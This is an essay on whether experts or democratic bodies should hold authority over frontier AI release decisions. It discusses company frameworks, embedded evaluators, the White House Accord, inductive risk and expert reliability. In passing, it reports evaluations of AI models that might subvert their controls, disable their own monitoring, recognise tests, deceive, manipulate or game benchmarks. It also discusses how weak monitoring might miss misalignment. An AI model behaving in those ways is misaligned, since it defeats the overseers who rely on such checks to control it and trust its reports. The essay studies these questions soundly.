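# Epistocracy and democratic authority over frontier AI decisions

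## What epistocracy means and who decides about frontier AI now

Epistocracy is a system that gives people political power, or more of it, because they are more knowledgeable or competent. It has obvious appeal for decisions about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, because few people understand how these systems work and a mistake could hurt many people who had no part in it. But these decisions also require judging how much risk is worth taking for what benefit, and engineers have no evident advantage over anyone else in making that judgment.

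### The terms

*What's Wrong with an Epistocratic Council?* (Vandamme, 2019) describes democracy as resting on formal political equality, in which each person has one vote, both in choosing representatives and in judging them afterwards. An epistocracy may depart from this by dropping elections, restricting the vote or giving some citizens several votes. It may also free its rulers from answering to the whole population. Hereditary monarchies and military governments do these things too, but an epistocracy also has some mechanism that picks people for their wisdom or expertise.

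Technocracy, a looser term, usually means government by people with technical training, such as economists or engineers, who choose the means to ends that everyone supposedly shares. An epistocrat may also claim better judgment about the ends.

Authority is the right to make decisions for others that they have a duty to follow. Legitimacy is the moral permission to enforce a decision on the people it binds. If a council with both fines a driver for parking, its legitimacy means it may collect the fine, and its authority means she ought to pay even if she thinks the space should have been free.

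The word "authority" can also mean a person who is merely worth believing, and much of the case for expert rule relies on this double meaning. A doctor might tell a patient that an operation has a nine in ten chance of curing him and a one in a hundred chance of killing him. The patient has every reason to believe the figures but no duty to have the operation. If he refuses, the doctor may argue with him and think him foolish, but she may not operate. The philosopher David Estlund calls the step from knowing better to being in charge the expert/boss fallacy.

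Doctors do sometimes give orders. For example, a public health officer can order someone with a dangerous infection to stay at home. That power comes from a law that a legislature passed and can repeal, and it belongs to the office, so a more skilled doctor who doesn't hold the office lacks it.

Frontier AI differs from the example in who bears the risk. The patient bears most of it himself, so he can consent for himself. A company that releases a model does not order anyone to do anything, but it does decide how much of a certain risk other people will live with, and it cannot get consent from each of them. Some collective procedure has to take the place of individual consent, and the dispute over epistocracy is about which procedure can.

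### From Plato to Estlund

Plato made the best-known early case for the idea in the *Republic*, in the fourth century BC, where he argued that cities would have no rest from their troubles until philosophers ruled them. He compared a badly governed city to a ship whose sailors fight over the helm, though none of them has learned navigation, and dismiss the one true navigator as a stargazer. Plato's philosophers have more than technical skill, because they also know what is good and therefore where the ship should go. People who use the comparison to argue for rule by engineers leave out that part of his claim.

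In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill argued that nearly everyone should have a vote, but that better educated people should have more votes than others. He would have liked to test education directly, by public examination. Failing that, he used occupation as a rough substitute and proposed extra votes for employers, foremen, members of the professions and graduates. He also argued that the educated must never have so many votes that, as a class, they could outvote everybody else. Britain long had a weak version of such a scheme. Graduates of certain universities could vote for a university MP as well as in the constituency where they lived, until Parliament abolished the university seats in 1948.

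Estlund coined the word "epistocracy" in his 2003 essay *Why Not Epistocracy?* to name a view he rejected, though he granted its most plausible premise, that some people know better than others. He developed his reply in *Democratic Authority* (2008). Others, above all Jason Brennan, have since adopted the name for a position they defend. Brennan's proposals include a council whose members must pass a competency exam to join.

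### Rule, delegation and advice

Experts rule in their own right when their power rests on their knowledge and no elected body can overrule them. Plato's philosophers are the pure case. Under delegation, a democratic body lets experts make a decision within set limits and can take it back. Many legislatures have delegated decisions about interest rates and the licensing of medicines in this way. When experts only advise, somebody else decides and is free to ignore them.

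Arguments about AI often confuse expert rule with authority that a legislature delegates to experts. A defender of expert rule might cite a well-run central bank, even though the bank works to a mandate written by a legislature. A critic makes the same mistake by attacking a proposed AI regulator as rule by experts when the legislature could repeal the regulator's powers.

Epistocracy can be hard to distinguish from delegation or expert advice. Vandamme notes that people disagree about unelected bodies answerable to elected ones. Some count them as democratic because their legitimacy derives indirectly from an authorised body. Others see central banks and the European Commission as epistocratic institutions inside a more or less democratic arrangement. Delegation seems the right word as long as the elected body can really take the decision back, which becomes harder when it no longer understands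 what it has handed over. Similarly, a minister who has only one adviser and cannot check that adviser's evidence makes the decision in name only. Both are real risks with frontier AI because the companies hold most of the evidence.

### Who takes each decision today

In the United States and the European Union, five kinds of decision matter most.

| Decision | Who takes it | What outsiders can do |
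|---|---|---|
| Training a more capable model | The company | The law demands risk assessment and paperwork, but no permit |
| Releasing it | The company, under its own safety framework | The European Commission can act against a model in the EU; the US government tests some models by agreement |
| Access to the model and to the evidence about it | The company | Evaluators and governments can negotiate terms |
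| Disclosing dangerous findings | Mostly the company | The law requires reports of certain serious incidents |
| The pace of development | Each company for itself, with an eye on its rivals | Governments could legislate; the White House has preferred voluntary pledges |

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company decides whether to release a model. Before deployment, OpenAI tests whether the model may have reached a new tier of dangerous capability. It then makes what it calls a holistic judgment of all the evidence, including any findings from outside experts. If the risk remaining after safeguards is above an acceptable level, OpenAI holds the model back until further safeguards reduce it. Otherwise, the company may deploy the model, and it records why it considers the risk acceptable, with recommendations from its internal Safety Advisory Group. The harms covered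 include a model contributing materially to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. OpenAI decides what level of risk is acceptable, and the framework does not require it to follow the advice of any outside experts it consults.

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, relies on published risk reports. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, has sections on those reports, their external review and governance. The research organisation GovAI examined an earlier version in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Under that version, the company assesses both the overall risk and the marginal risk, which is roughly what its own model adds to the existing danger. If a decision to go ahead rests partly on the marginal risk, it needs approval from both the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake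 in Anthropic that elects some of its directors. Anthropic can also state in the reports that the risk from the industry as a whole is unacceptably high and still proceed. This candid provision shows that nobody decides how fast the whole industry moves, since each company sets only its own pace.

None of this makes the companies an epistocracy in Vandamme's sense. Their power comes from ownership, investment and success in building the technology, and no procedure picked their leaders for wisdom about public risk. Like an epistocracy, though, they do not have to answer to the population as a whole. The argument from knowledge comes later, as a reason to leave the decisions with them.

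### The embedded evaluators

Outside reviewers used to see much less than they do now. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on the older terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto the review's publication or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, though METR made small changes after hearing the company's comments.

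On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic can still require redactions of some sensitive findings. The company's reasoning bears on the problem of unequal knowledge. It wants to be accountable to the public for its decisions, but some of the evidence would help malicious actors or competitors if published, so it shows the evidence to evaluators, who report their conclusions. The public then has to trust the evaluators, so Anthropic wants them to have no equity in the company they assess.

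OpenAI followed on 16 November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The assignments are narrow. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. Apollo secured the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to examine how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task).

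OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access in September. Several safety researchers thought the result fell well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

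Even the most generous of these arrangements are only advisory. The evaluators inform the company and the public, but the company decides. It also chooses the evaluators and negotiates what they may see. Their reports could still matter a good deal to a legislature that wanted to act and had no other source of evidence.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. The accord's name is misleading because "super intelligence" here means AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*.

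*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of oversight. A company should have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team should check those controls, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should assess whether they work. An independent committee of the company's board should receive the reports and make sure someone fixes the problems, so the chain of reporting ends inside the company.

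The Accord creates no legal duties but leaves room for later laws. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while David Sacks, an AI adviser to the president, treated it as the companies' acceptance of responsibility.

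*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates set in December, after the companies met the administration's AI task force, which is chaired by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards in place, and it will aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The requests come from an elected president's officials, which makes the arrangement look somewhat democratic, but the Accord itself gives those officials no means of compelling the companies to respond.

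At the same meeting, participants repeated the government's view that AI companies' recent discoveries about the security of cryptography posed no "immediate and widespread threat", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share versions of their models before release with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. The public knows less about the wider federal process. In September a group of policy advocates asked the president to release the voluntary framework behind an executive order of 2 June (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Officials accountable to voters were using this review procedure while it was still unavailable to the public.

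### The binding duties

California and the EU do have laws that apply to frontier AI companies. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, issue a transparency report with a new model and report critical safety incidents. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and a Code of Practice gives them a recognised way to show that they comply. OpenAI wrote its framework to meet both laws. Under the European rules, it commits to revising its report on a model if the grounds for calling the risk acceptable have materially weakened, and to considering every six months whether its most capable models need a new report.

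These duties concern how a company decides and what it must disclose. Neither law sets a maximum level of risk for all models, so the company still judges what is acceptable and gives its reasons. The AI Act goes further in letting the European Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine a provider that refuses. Europe's legislators gave the Commission that power and can amend it, so it is delegation in the proper sense. It is also the closest thing described here to a public veto.

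### The order of the questions

Whether power should stay where it is or move to regulators, legislatures or citizens depends on several questions. People tend to argue about them all at once, but they are easier to answer in sequence. For instance, if experts turn out to be unreliable on some point, there is little need to ask whether their knowledge of it entitles them to rule.

1. Which parts of the decision are matters of fact, and which depend on values?
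2. On the matters of fact, how far do the experts deserve belief?
3. Where they do know better, does that give them a right to decide for everyone else, or do political equality and the judgment of larger groups count against it?
4. Who should set the level of risk that people must live with, and could anyone be an expert in that?
5. Which institution can bring the knowledge to bear and still rest on the consent of the people affected?

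## Separating the questions of fact from the questions of value

Suppose a company has trained a new model and must decide whether to release it. Let p be the probability that release causes a catastrophe, L the loss if it does, and B the benefit if all goes well. Holding the model back counts as zero. The expected value of release is the benefit and the loss, each multiplied by its probability:

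(1 − p) × B − p × L

A risk-neutral decider looks only at this sum and releases the model if it is above zero. That is the same as releasing only if

p < B / (B + L)

The right-hand side is the decider's threshold, the probability of catastrophe at which release and holding back come out equal.

### Two people who agree about the risk

Ruth and Daniel have read the same test results and agree that p is 0.5%. They also agree on how many people a catastrophe would kill and what good the model would do. Ruth thinks the catastrophe would be 99 times as bad as the benefit is good, so she sets L at 99B. Her threshold is B/100B, or 1%, so she would release the model. Daniel sets L at 999B, which makes his threshold 0.1%, so he would hold it back. The expected value of release is about 0.5B under Ruth's valuation and −4B under Daniel's.

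They disagree about values, so a better estimate of p would not resolve their dispute, but it could make the dispute irrelevant to the decision. If new tests put p at 0.05%, both would release, and at 2% both would hold. More testing is therefore worth paying for even when people disagree about values, as long as it has a fair chance of moving the estimate outside the range between their thresholds.

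If Ruth and Daniel had both set L at 99B, but Daniel thought p was 2%, they would have disagreed about a fact. A disagreement about L can be factual too, for instance if Daniel expects ten times as many deaths. They have to agree on what would happen before they can find out whether they differ over values.

### The values inside the formula

The formula gives holding back a value of zero, which is one of several choices that the algebra doesn't make obvious. Suppose Daniel learns that, even if this company waits, its rivals' models carry a 0.45% chance of the same catastrophe. Holding back then has an expected loss of about 4.5B, against 4B for release, so he should now favour release. What the rivals will do is a question of fact. But Daniel may also believe that a company shouldn't add to a danger merely because others have created most of it, and he can't test that belief by forecasting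 what the rivals will do.

Another choice is risk neutrality. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, used the example of a bet on whether the ice on a lake will hold a skater. Someone who thinks the ice is four times as likely to hold as to break should take an even bet of $1, which is worth 60 cents on average. The same bet at $1,000 is worth $600 on average, but it would be a bad bet for a person of moderate means. The usual remedy is to count what the money is worth to the bettor instead of the dollar amount. Ruth could likewise make L larger to reflect how much worse it is to lose everything than to lose a little.

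Some people prefer a more cautious rule, minimax, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If holding back really counts as zero, minimax forbids release however small p is, because only release can end in catastrophe. Jeffrey thought minimax far too pessimistic as a general policy. He accepted that maximum caution is right for some decisions, but said nobody had explained which ones.

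The formula also adds up gains and losses that fall on different people. Imagine a model that would save 100 million users $100 each, a benefit of $10 billion. If things go wrong, 1,000 people die, and the company counts each death as a $10 million loss, for a total of $10 billion. The threshold is then 50%, so the company could accept a 49% chance of killing 1,000 people so that its users save $100 each. Most people would object, and many still would if the company doubled the price it put on a life. They think small savings for many people can't make up for the deaths of others who never agreed to the risk.

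Future people raise a similar problem. Suppose Ruth's figure of 99B covers only people now alive, and the catastrophe is human extinction. If she adds nine times that amount for the loss of future generations, L rises to 990B, her threshold falls to about 0.1%, and she agrees with Daniel. B may hardly change, because later generations would probably still get most of the benefits if the company only delayed the model. How many people might live in the future is a factual question, though a very hard one. Whether it is a loss if they never exist is a question of value, and so is the choice of a discount rate. At 3% a year, a death a century from now counts for about a nineteenth of a death today.

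### How values enter the estimate of p

Values can affect the engineers' estimate of p, even if somebody else weighs L against B. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, began from the premise that scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their job. Since evidence never fully proves a hypothesis, they must decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. An inspector checking a drug for a lethal dose of poison needs to be surer than one checking a batch of belt buckles. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever framed the question that way.

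Inductive risk is philosophers' term for the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a factual claim. Writers before Rudner had pointed out that scientists' values guide what they choose to study, and the standard answer was that this choice comes before the science begins. Rudner's argument is harder to dismiss because it concerns the step at which a scientist draws a conclusion.

In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Douglas found the same problem at earlier stages of research. Her examples come from animal studies of dioxin, a pollutant suspected of causing cancer. Researchers must choose how large a difference between dosed and undosed rats to treat as real. If the standard is strict, they will miss some harm, which the public will suffer, and if it is lax, they will raise false alarms, and industry will pay for needless regulation. Using more rats would reduce both kinds of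 error, but a two-year study of 200 rats cost about $3 million.

The next choice is how to read the data. Pathologists examined the rat-liver slides from one influential 1978 study three times and counted a different number of tumours each time. In the last review, seven experts could not agree and settled the matter by majority vote. Interpreting the results also takes judgment. The rats given the lowest dose showed no significant increase in cancer. That dose might have been safe, but with only 50 rats in each group, the study could not have detected a rise of one percentage point. Countries that assumed a safe dose existed allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that did not.

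Douglas gives values only an indirect role here. They can affect how much evidence a scientist demands, but they can't serve as evidence, so wanting dioxin to be harmless is no reason to believe it is.

Evaluators of AI models face a similar trade-off. Suppose they give a model 50 chances to disable its own monitoring and it never does. If the true rate were 1%, they would see 50 clean runs about 60% of the time. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, they need about 300 clean runs, and for 99% confidence about 460. These figures assume that the runs are independent and resemble real use, which is open to doubt. Evaluators can't determine from the data which level of confidence to require. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies Rudner's and Douglas's argument to a machine-learning contest to predict people's life outcomes. If researchers wrongly conclude that lives are hard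 to predict, public programmes may help people less effectively. The opposite mistake could lead officials to expect too much of algorithms.

### Can scientists simply report the probabilities?

Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists should neither accept nor reject hypotheses. Suppose they have tested a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. A doctor who wants to inoculate a child needs more assurance than a vet who wants to inoculate a monkey, so no single verdict can suit both. The scientists should tell both the probability that the batch contains live virus and let each decide. Similarly, evaluators could report that p is 0.5% and leave Ruth and Daniel to apply their own thresholds.

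Rudner had foreseen this reply. On his view, anyone who reports a probability of 0.5% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.5%, and the evidence for that may also be thin. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he admitted that Rudner's objection was among the weightiest to his view and that the difficulties might be fatal.

*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz 2013) offers a stronger version of the reply, in which scientists need not give a probability at all. They can report a range, show how the result changes under different assumptions, or say only that an outcome is possible. Betz's model is the guidance that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gives its authors, which distinguishes six states of knowledge, from a poorly understood process to a full probability distribution, and suggests what kind of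 statement fits each. He defends this approach because he wants elected institutions to set a society's goals, and he fears that experts who build their own values into their findings will end up setting those goals instead.

Douglas objected in later work that a scientist must still judge whether a statement of uncertainty is accurate enough. Betz answers that scientists can keep weakening a claim until it is as certain as the claim that plutonium is toxic, so that policymakers don't need to worry about it being wrong.

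Betz is right that some hedged claims are practically certain, but they can be too weak to guide a decision. "This model might help someone build a weapon" is almost certainly true, but it gives Ruth and Daniel no idea of p. If the evaluators report a range from 0.05% to 2%, it includes both of their thresholds, so neither knows what to do. To narrow the range, somebody has to accept a greater chance of error. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, similarly argues that advisers cannot avoid value judgments because of the form in which they have to communicate their results. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, defend the inductive-risk argument in risk assessment by arguing that inquiry involves trade-offs no formal method can resolve.

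Even a wide range lets the person accountable for the decision see that there is a choice to make, which a confident single figure does not.

### When the answer must be pass or fail

A safety evaluation often has to end in a pass or a fail, because a company's policy requires different safeguards for each result. The release formula applies here too. Let M be the harm from passing a dangerous model and F the harm from failing a harmless one. A risk-neutral evaluator should pass the model only if the probability that it is dangerous is below F / (F + M). An evaluator who thinks a missed danger is 99 times as bad as a false alarm should therefore require a probability below 1%.

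Anthropic had to reach such a verdict on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It concluded that the model was not close to fully automating AI research, and that the risk of catastrophe from the model automating research in any field was very low. Most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the model, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the survey. The crucial question was whether, within three months and with modest improvements to its tools, the model could stand in for an entry-level researcher. The lowest answer employees could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%.

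Five of the 16 participants at first gave a different answer. Anthropic followed up with those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a no.

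METR still agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests supported that conclusion, and the public had used the model for months with no credible reports that it had automated a dangerous field of research. So the verdict was probably correct, but the survey could not have justified it. Showing that the chance is below 50% is enough for a pass only if missing a dangerous model is no worse than raising a false alarm, and hardly anyone believes that about a catastrophe. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%.

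Anthropic also followed up only with the people whose answers implied more risk, so it could correct answers that overstated the risk but not find those that understated it. METR had no reason to think that the company had pressed these people hard, though it saw only summaries of the exchanges. Anthropic (2026) had acknowledged that ruling out this threshold was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

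Jeffrey's and Betz's advice would have helped up to a point. Anthropic could have published every answer, including the missing one, and said how low a probability the evidence could support. Someone would still have had to decide whether that was a pass or a fail. Whoever decides how much proof a pass requires is making the value judgment, and a company can at least make that decision openly and in advance.

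Anthropic's earlier policy partly separated the questions of fact from the questions of value. It required stricter safeguards if a model reached a danger threshold or if the company had not determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. In May 2025 Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model needed them. Such a rule puts the burden of proof on showing that a model is safe, and accepts more false alarms to miss fewer dangers. The company still had to judge how far below the threshold was far enough.

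### Sorting the questions

These questions help to take a disputed release apart:

1. If everyone knew exactly what would happen, would they still disagree? If so, at least part of the dispute is about values.
2. If not, what evidence would settle the matter, and can anyone get it before the decision?
3. How much evidence did somebody treat as enough, and which mistake does that make more likely?
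4. Whose gains and losses do B and L include, and how much weight does each group get?
5. What does the decider assume will happen if the company holds the model back?
6. Does the choice change anywhere within the range of p and L that informed people defend? If it doesn't, they can act without settling their differences.

Technical reports sometimes present value judgments as findings. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), from Shanghai AI Laboratory, reported that no model it tested crossed its "yellow lines" for cyber offence or uncontrolled AI research, "indicating manageable risk levels". Whether a model crossed a line is a question of fact once someone has drawn the line, but whether the risk below it is manageable depends on how much risk people are willing to accept. The researchers were more careful about biological and chemical risks, saying they could not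 rule out that most of the models had crossed the line.

Anthropic's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons raises a similar difficulty. Anthropic says a model reaches the threshold if it can "significantly assist" people with basic scientific training in obtaining or using such weapons. Testers can measure how much a model helps, but calling that help significant takes a further judgment. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found the risk "very low, but not fully negligible", which also includes a view about which risks people may neglect. Betz's defence does not cover words like these, which both describe and evaluate, and he says they need a separate argument.

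Other signs are easy to miss in a long report:

- The writers use a conventional cut-off, such as 95% confidence, and never say why it suits this decision.
- They treat a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety, although their tests were too few or too weak to find the danger.
- They recheck alarming results and leave reassuring ones alone.
- They give a single figure for the risk when the plausible range extends to both sides of the threshold.
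- Experts agree on all the test results and still disagree about whether to release the model. Another expert in the same subject is unlikely to settle this, unless that person is also a better judge of what matters.

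## Checking how far AI experts can be relied on

Ruth and Daniel could argue about values because they already agreed on p, the probability of catastrophe. Real experts seldom agree on it, and Field (2025) tries to explain why in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks it is effectively zero. At least one of them must be badly wrong, and a layperson cannot find out which by redoing their work.

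Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked whether novices can have good reasons to trust one expert over another while they remain novices. In his strong sense, an expert has many true beliefs about a subject and can use them to answer new questions. In a weaker sense, an expert only has to know the evidence and what the leading people in the field think of it. Yampolskiy and LeCun disagree about AI catastrophe, so at most one of them can be an expert on it in the strong sense, though both may be in the weak sense.

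Goldman suggests that novices judge experts by their arguments, their credentials, their interests and biases, their track records, and how many other experts agree with them. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* replies that such methods won't reliably make a novice's judgment better justified. That worry is fair for questions about catastrophe, but the methods work better on narrower questions about AI, so it helps to ask which of an expert's claims deserve belief.

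### Arguments

Novices can rarely judge an expert's premises, or how well they support the conclusion. But Goldman thinks they can sometimes learn from watching a debate. If one expert answers every objection and the other never manages to, the first probably knows more. Quick, smooth answers are a weaker sign, because people can practice them.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, at least gives critics specific claims to challenge. It makes eight main claims to support its conclusion that misalignment (models acting on aims their makers did not intend) poses a low risk. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The report also lists ways its case could fail, such as models recognizing tests more often than the company believes. A layperson can see from this where the argument might fail, but needs other specialists to judge whether it does.

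In METR's October review of the misalignment section, Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was probably low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. If the risk is low mainly because the models' capabilities are limited, it could rise as the models improve, even if the safeguards stay just as good.

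A similar disagreement followed over whether AI could dangerously speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on observations of current models.

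### What redaction hides

For its November review, METR saw a private version of the report and a good deal of other internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on the same access and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

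METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for those conclusions, because it was wary of helping competitors. METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know that some is missing, but they can't ask a specialist outside both organizations to examine it. Such a specialist might well read it differently, since METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to put it together.

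Withheld evidence can also change the conclusion. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues came to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples missing from the public version of the risk report. Anthropic may have had good security reasons for withholding these examples, but their absence left outsiders with too favourable a view of the monitoring.

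More disclosure wouldn't remove all the doubt. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that no settled methods exist for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to game them. Cotra worries that people are planning to audit safety claims before anyone knows how to state them in a form an auditor could check.

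### Agreement among experts

In May 2023, many of the best-known people in AI signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Goldman shows that how much a long list of signatures should count depends on whether the experts reached their views independently.

Suppose a novice gives a hypothesis H even odds, and then learns that expert X believes it. The novice should multiply the odds by

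P(X believes H, if H is true) / P(X believes H, if H is false)

If X is right 80% of the time either way, this ratio is 0.8/0.2, or 4, and the probability of H rises from 50% to 80%. If a second expert, Y, agrees, the novice should multiply again by

P(Y believes H, if X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, if X does and H is false)

If Y is equally reliable and worked independently, Y's agreement multiplies the odds by another factor of 4 and raises the probability to about 94%. If Y always copies X, the top and bottom of the ratio are both 1, so Y's agreement adds nothing, and neither would agreement from a hundred more copiers. Even if Y copies only some of the time, the agreement adds nothing as long as Y is just as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right.

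Few AI researchers form their views only by copying others, but many read the same papers and work for the same few companies. Sceptics about catastrophe can share assumptions too. A list of names on either side is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if each person had reached their view independently.

The largest survey of AI researchers avoids the problem of relying on one public statement, but not the problem of shared influences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Each participant received one of three questions about extinction. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Among the 1,321 people who answered it, the median was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures,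 which raised the mean to 16.2%. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

The answers were also sensitive to wording. Another version of the question asked only about extinction or disempowerment that results from humans being unable to control AI. That can't be more likely than either outcome from AI in general, but the median answer was higher, at 10%. The researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but an even chance of automating every occupation only by 2116, although the two ought to be much the same. A well-founded estimate would not move by decades when the question changes a little.

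Survey results also depend on who answers. The organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience a similar question about extinction, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer between 40% and 60% before the event began. People who go to an event about AI risk are not typical of other people. Grace and colleagues' respondents also chose to take part, though they came from a much broader group.

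### Credentials and kinds of expertise

Goldman treats credentials as a sort of agreement, because established experts grant them to people who have mastered what those experts think important. A doctorate in machine learning is good evidence that someone can train a model, but weaker evidence that they have studied how a model might escape control or how it would affect wages.

Field asked 111 AI experts about ideas in AI safety. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the prediction that systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as resources and their own survival. The least worried experts also tended to know the least about such ideas. This doesn't prove that the more worried experts are right, since people who already fear AI are more likely to read about its dangers. But if an expert has never heard an argument, their lack of worry doesn't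 show that they have a good reason to reject it.

The term "AI expertise" covers at least four skills: building models, measuring what they can do, forecasting their effects on society, and judging which policies would work. People who are good at one may be poor at another. Even measurement, the skill closest to building, has its own difficulties. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task a model can complete, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In a note published by METR in January (METR, 2026), one of the measure's main authors warned that people overstate its precision. For instance, it doesn't measure how long an AI can work alone.

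Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that METR drew many of its tasks from a pool in which about 34% have public solutions, which models may have seen in training. That could inflate the scores, though it is unclear how many such tasks METR used. It seems unlikely to explain the whole trend, since time horizons rose about sixfold in the nine months before METR's note. Any inflation matters more to someone using the graph to set a precise safety limit than to someone who only wants to know whether AI is improving quickly.

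### Interests

Money can bias honest experts as well as tempt dishonest ones. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

AI companies have an interest in finding their own models safe enough to release. They may also gain from making those models sound powerful, and nonprofits that study AI risk raise money more easily when the risk looks large. Goldman worries most about such bias when it affects a whole field, because a novice who asks for a second opinion will get one with the same bias.

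One remedy is to give more weight to what people say against their own interests. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) gives two examples. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", and it disclosed that it had overlooked an eleven-month gap in the classifiers (automatic filters) that help protect against chemical and biological misuse. The company had little to gain by exaggerating either problem, so these admissions need less outside support than its reassurances do.

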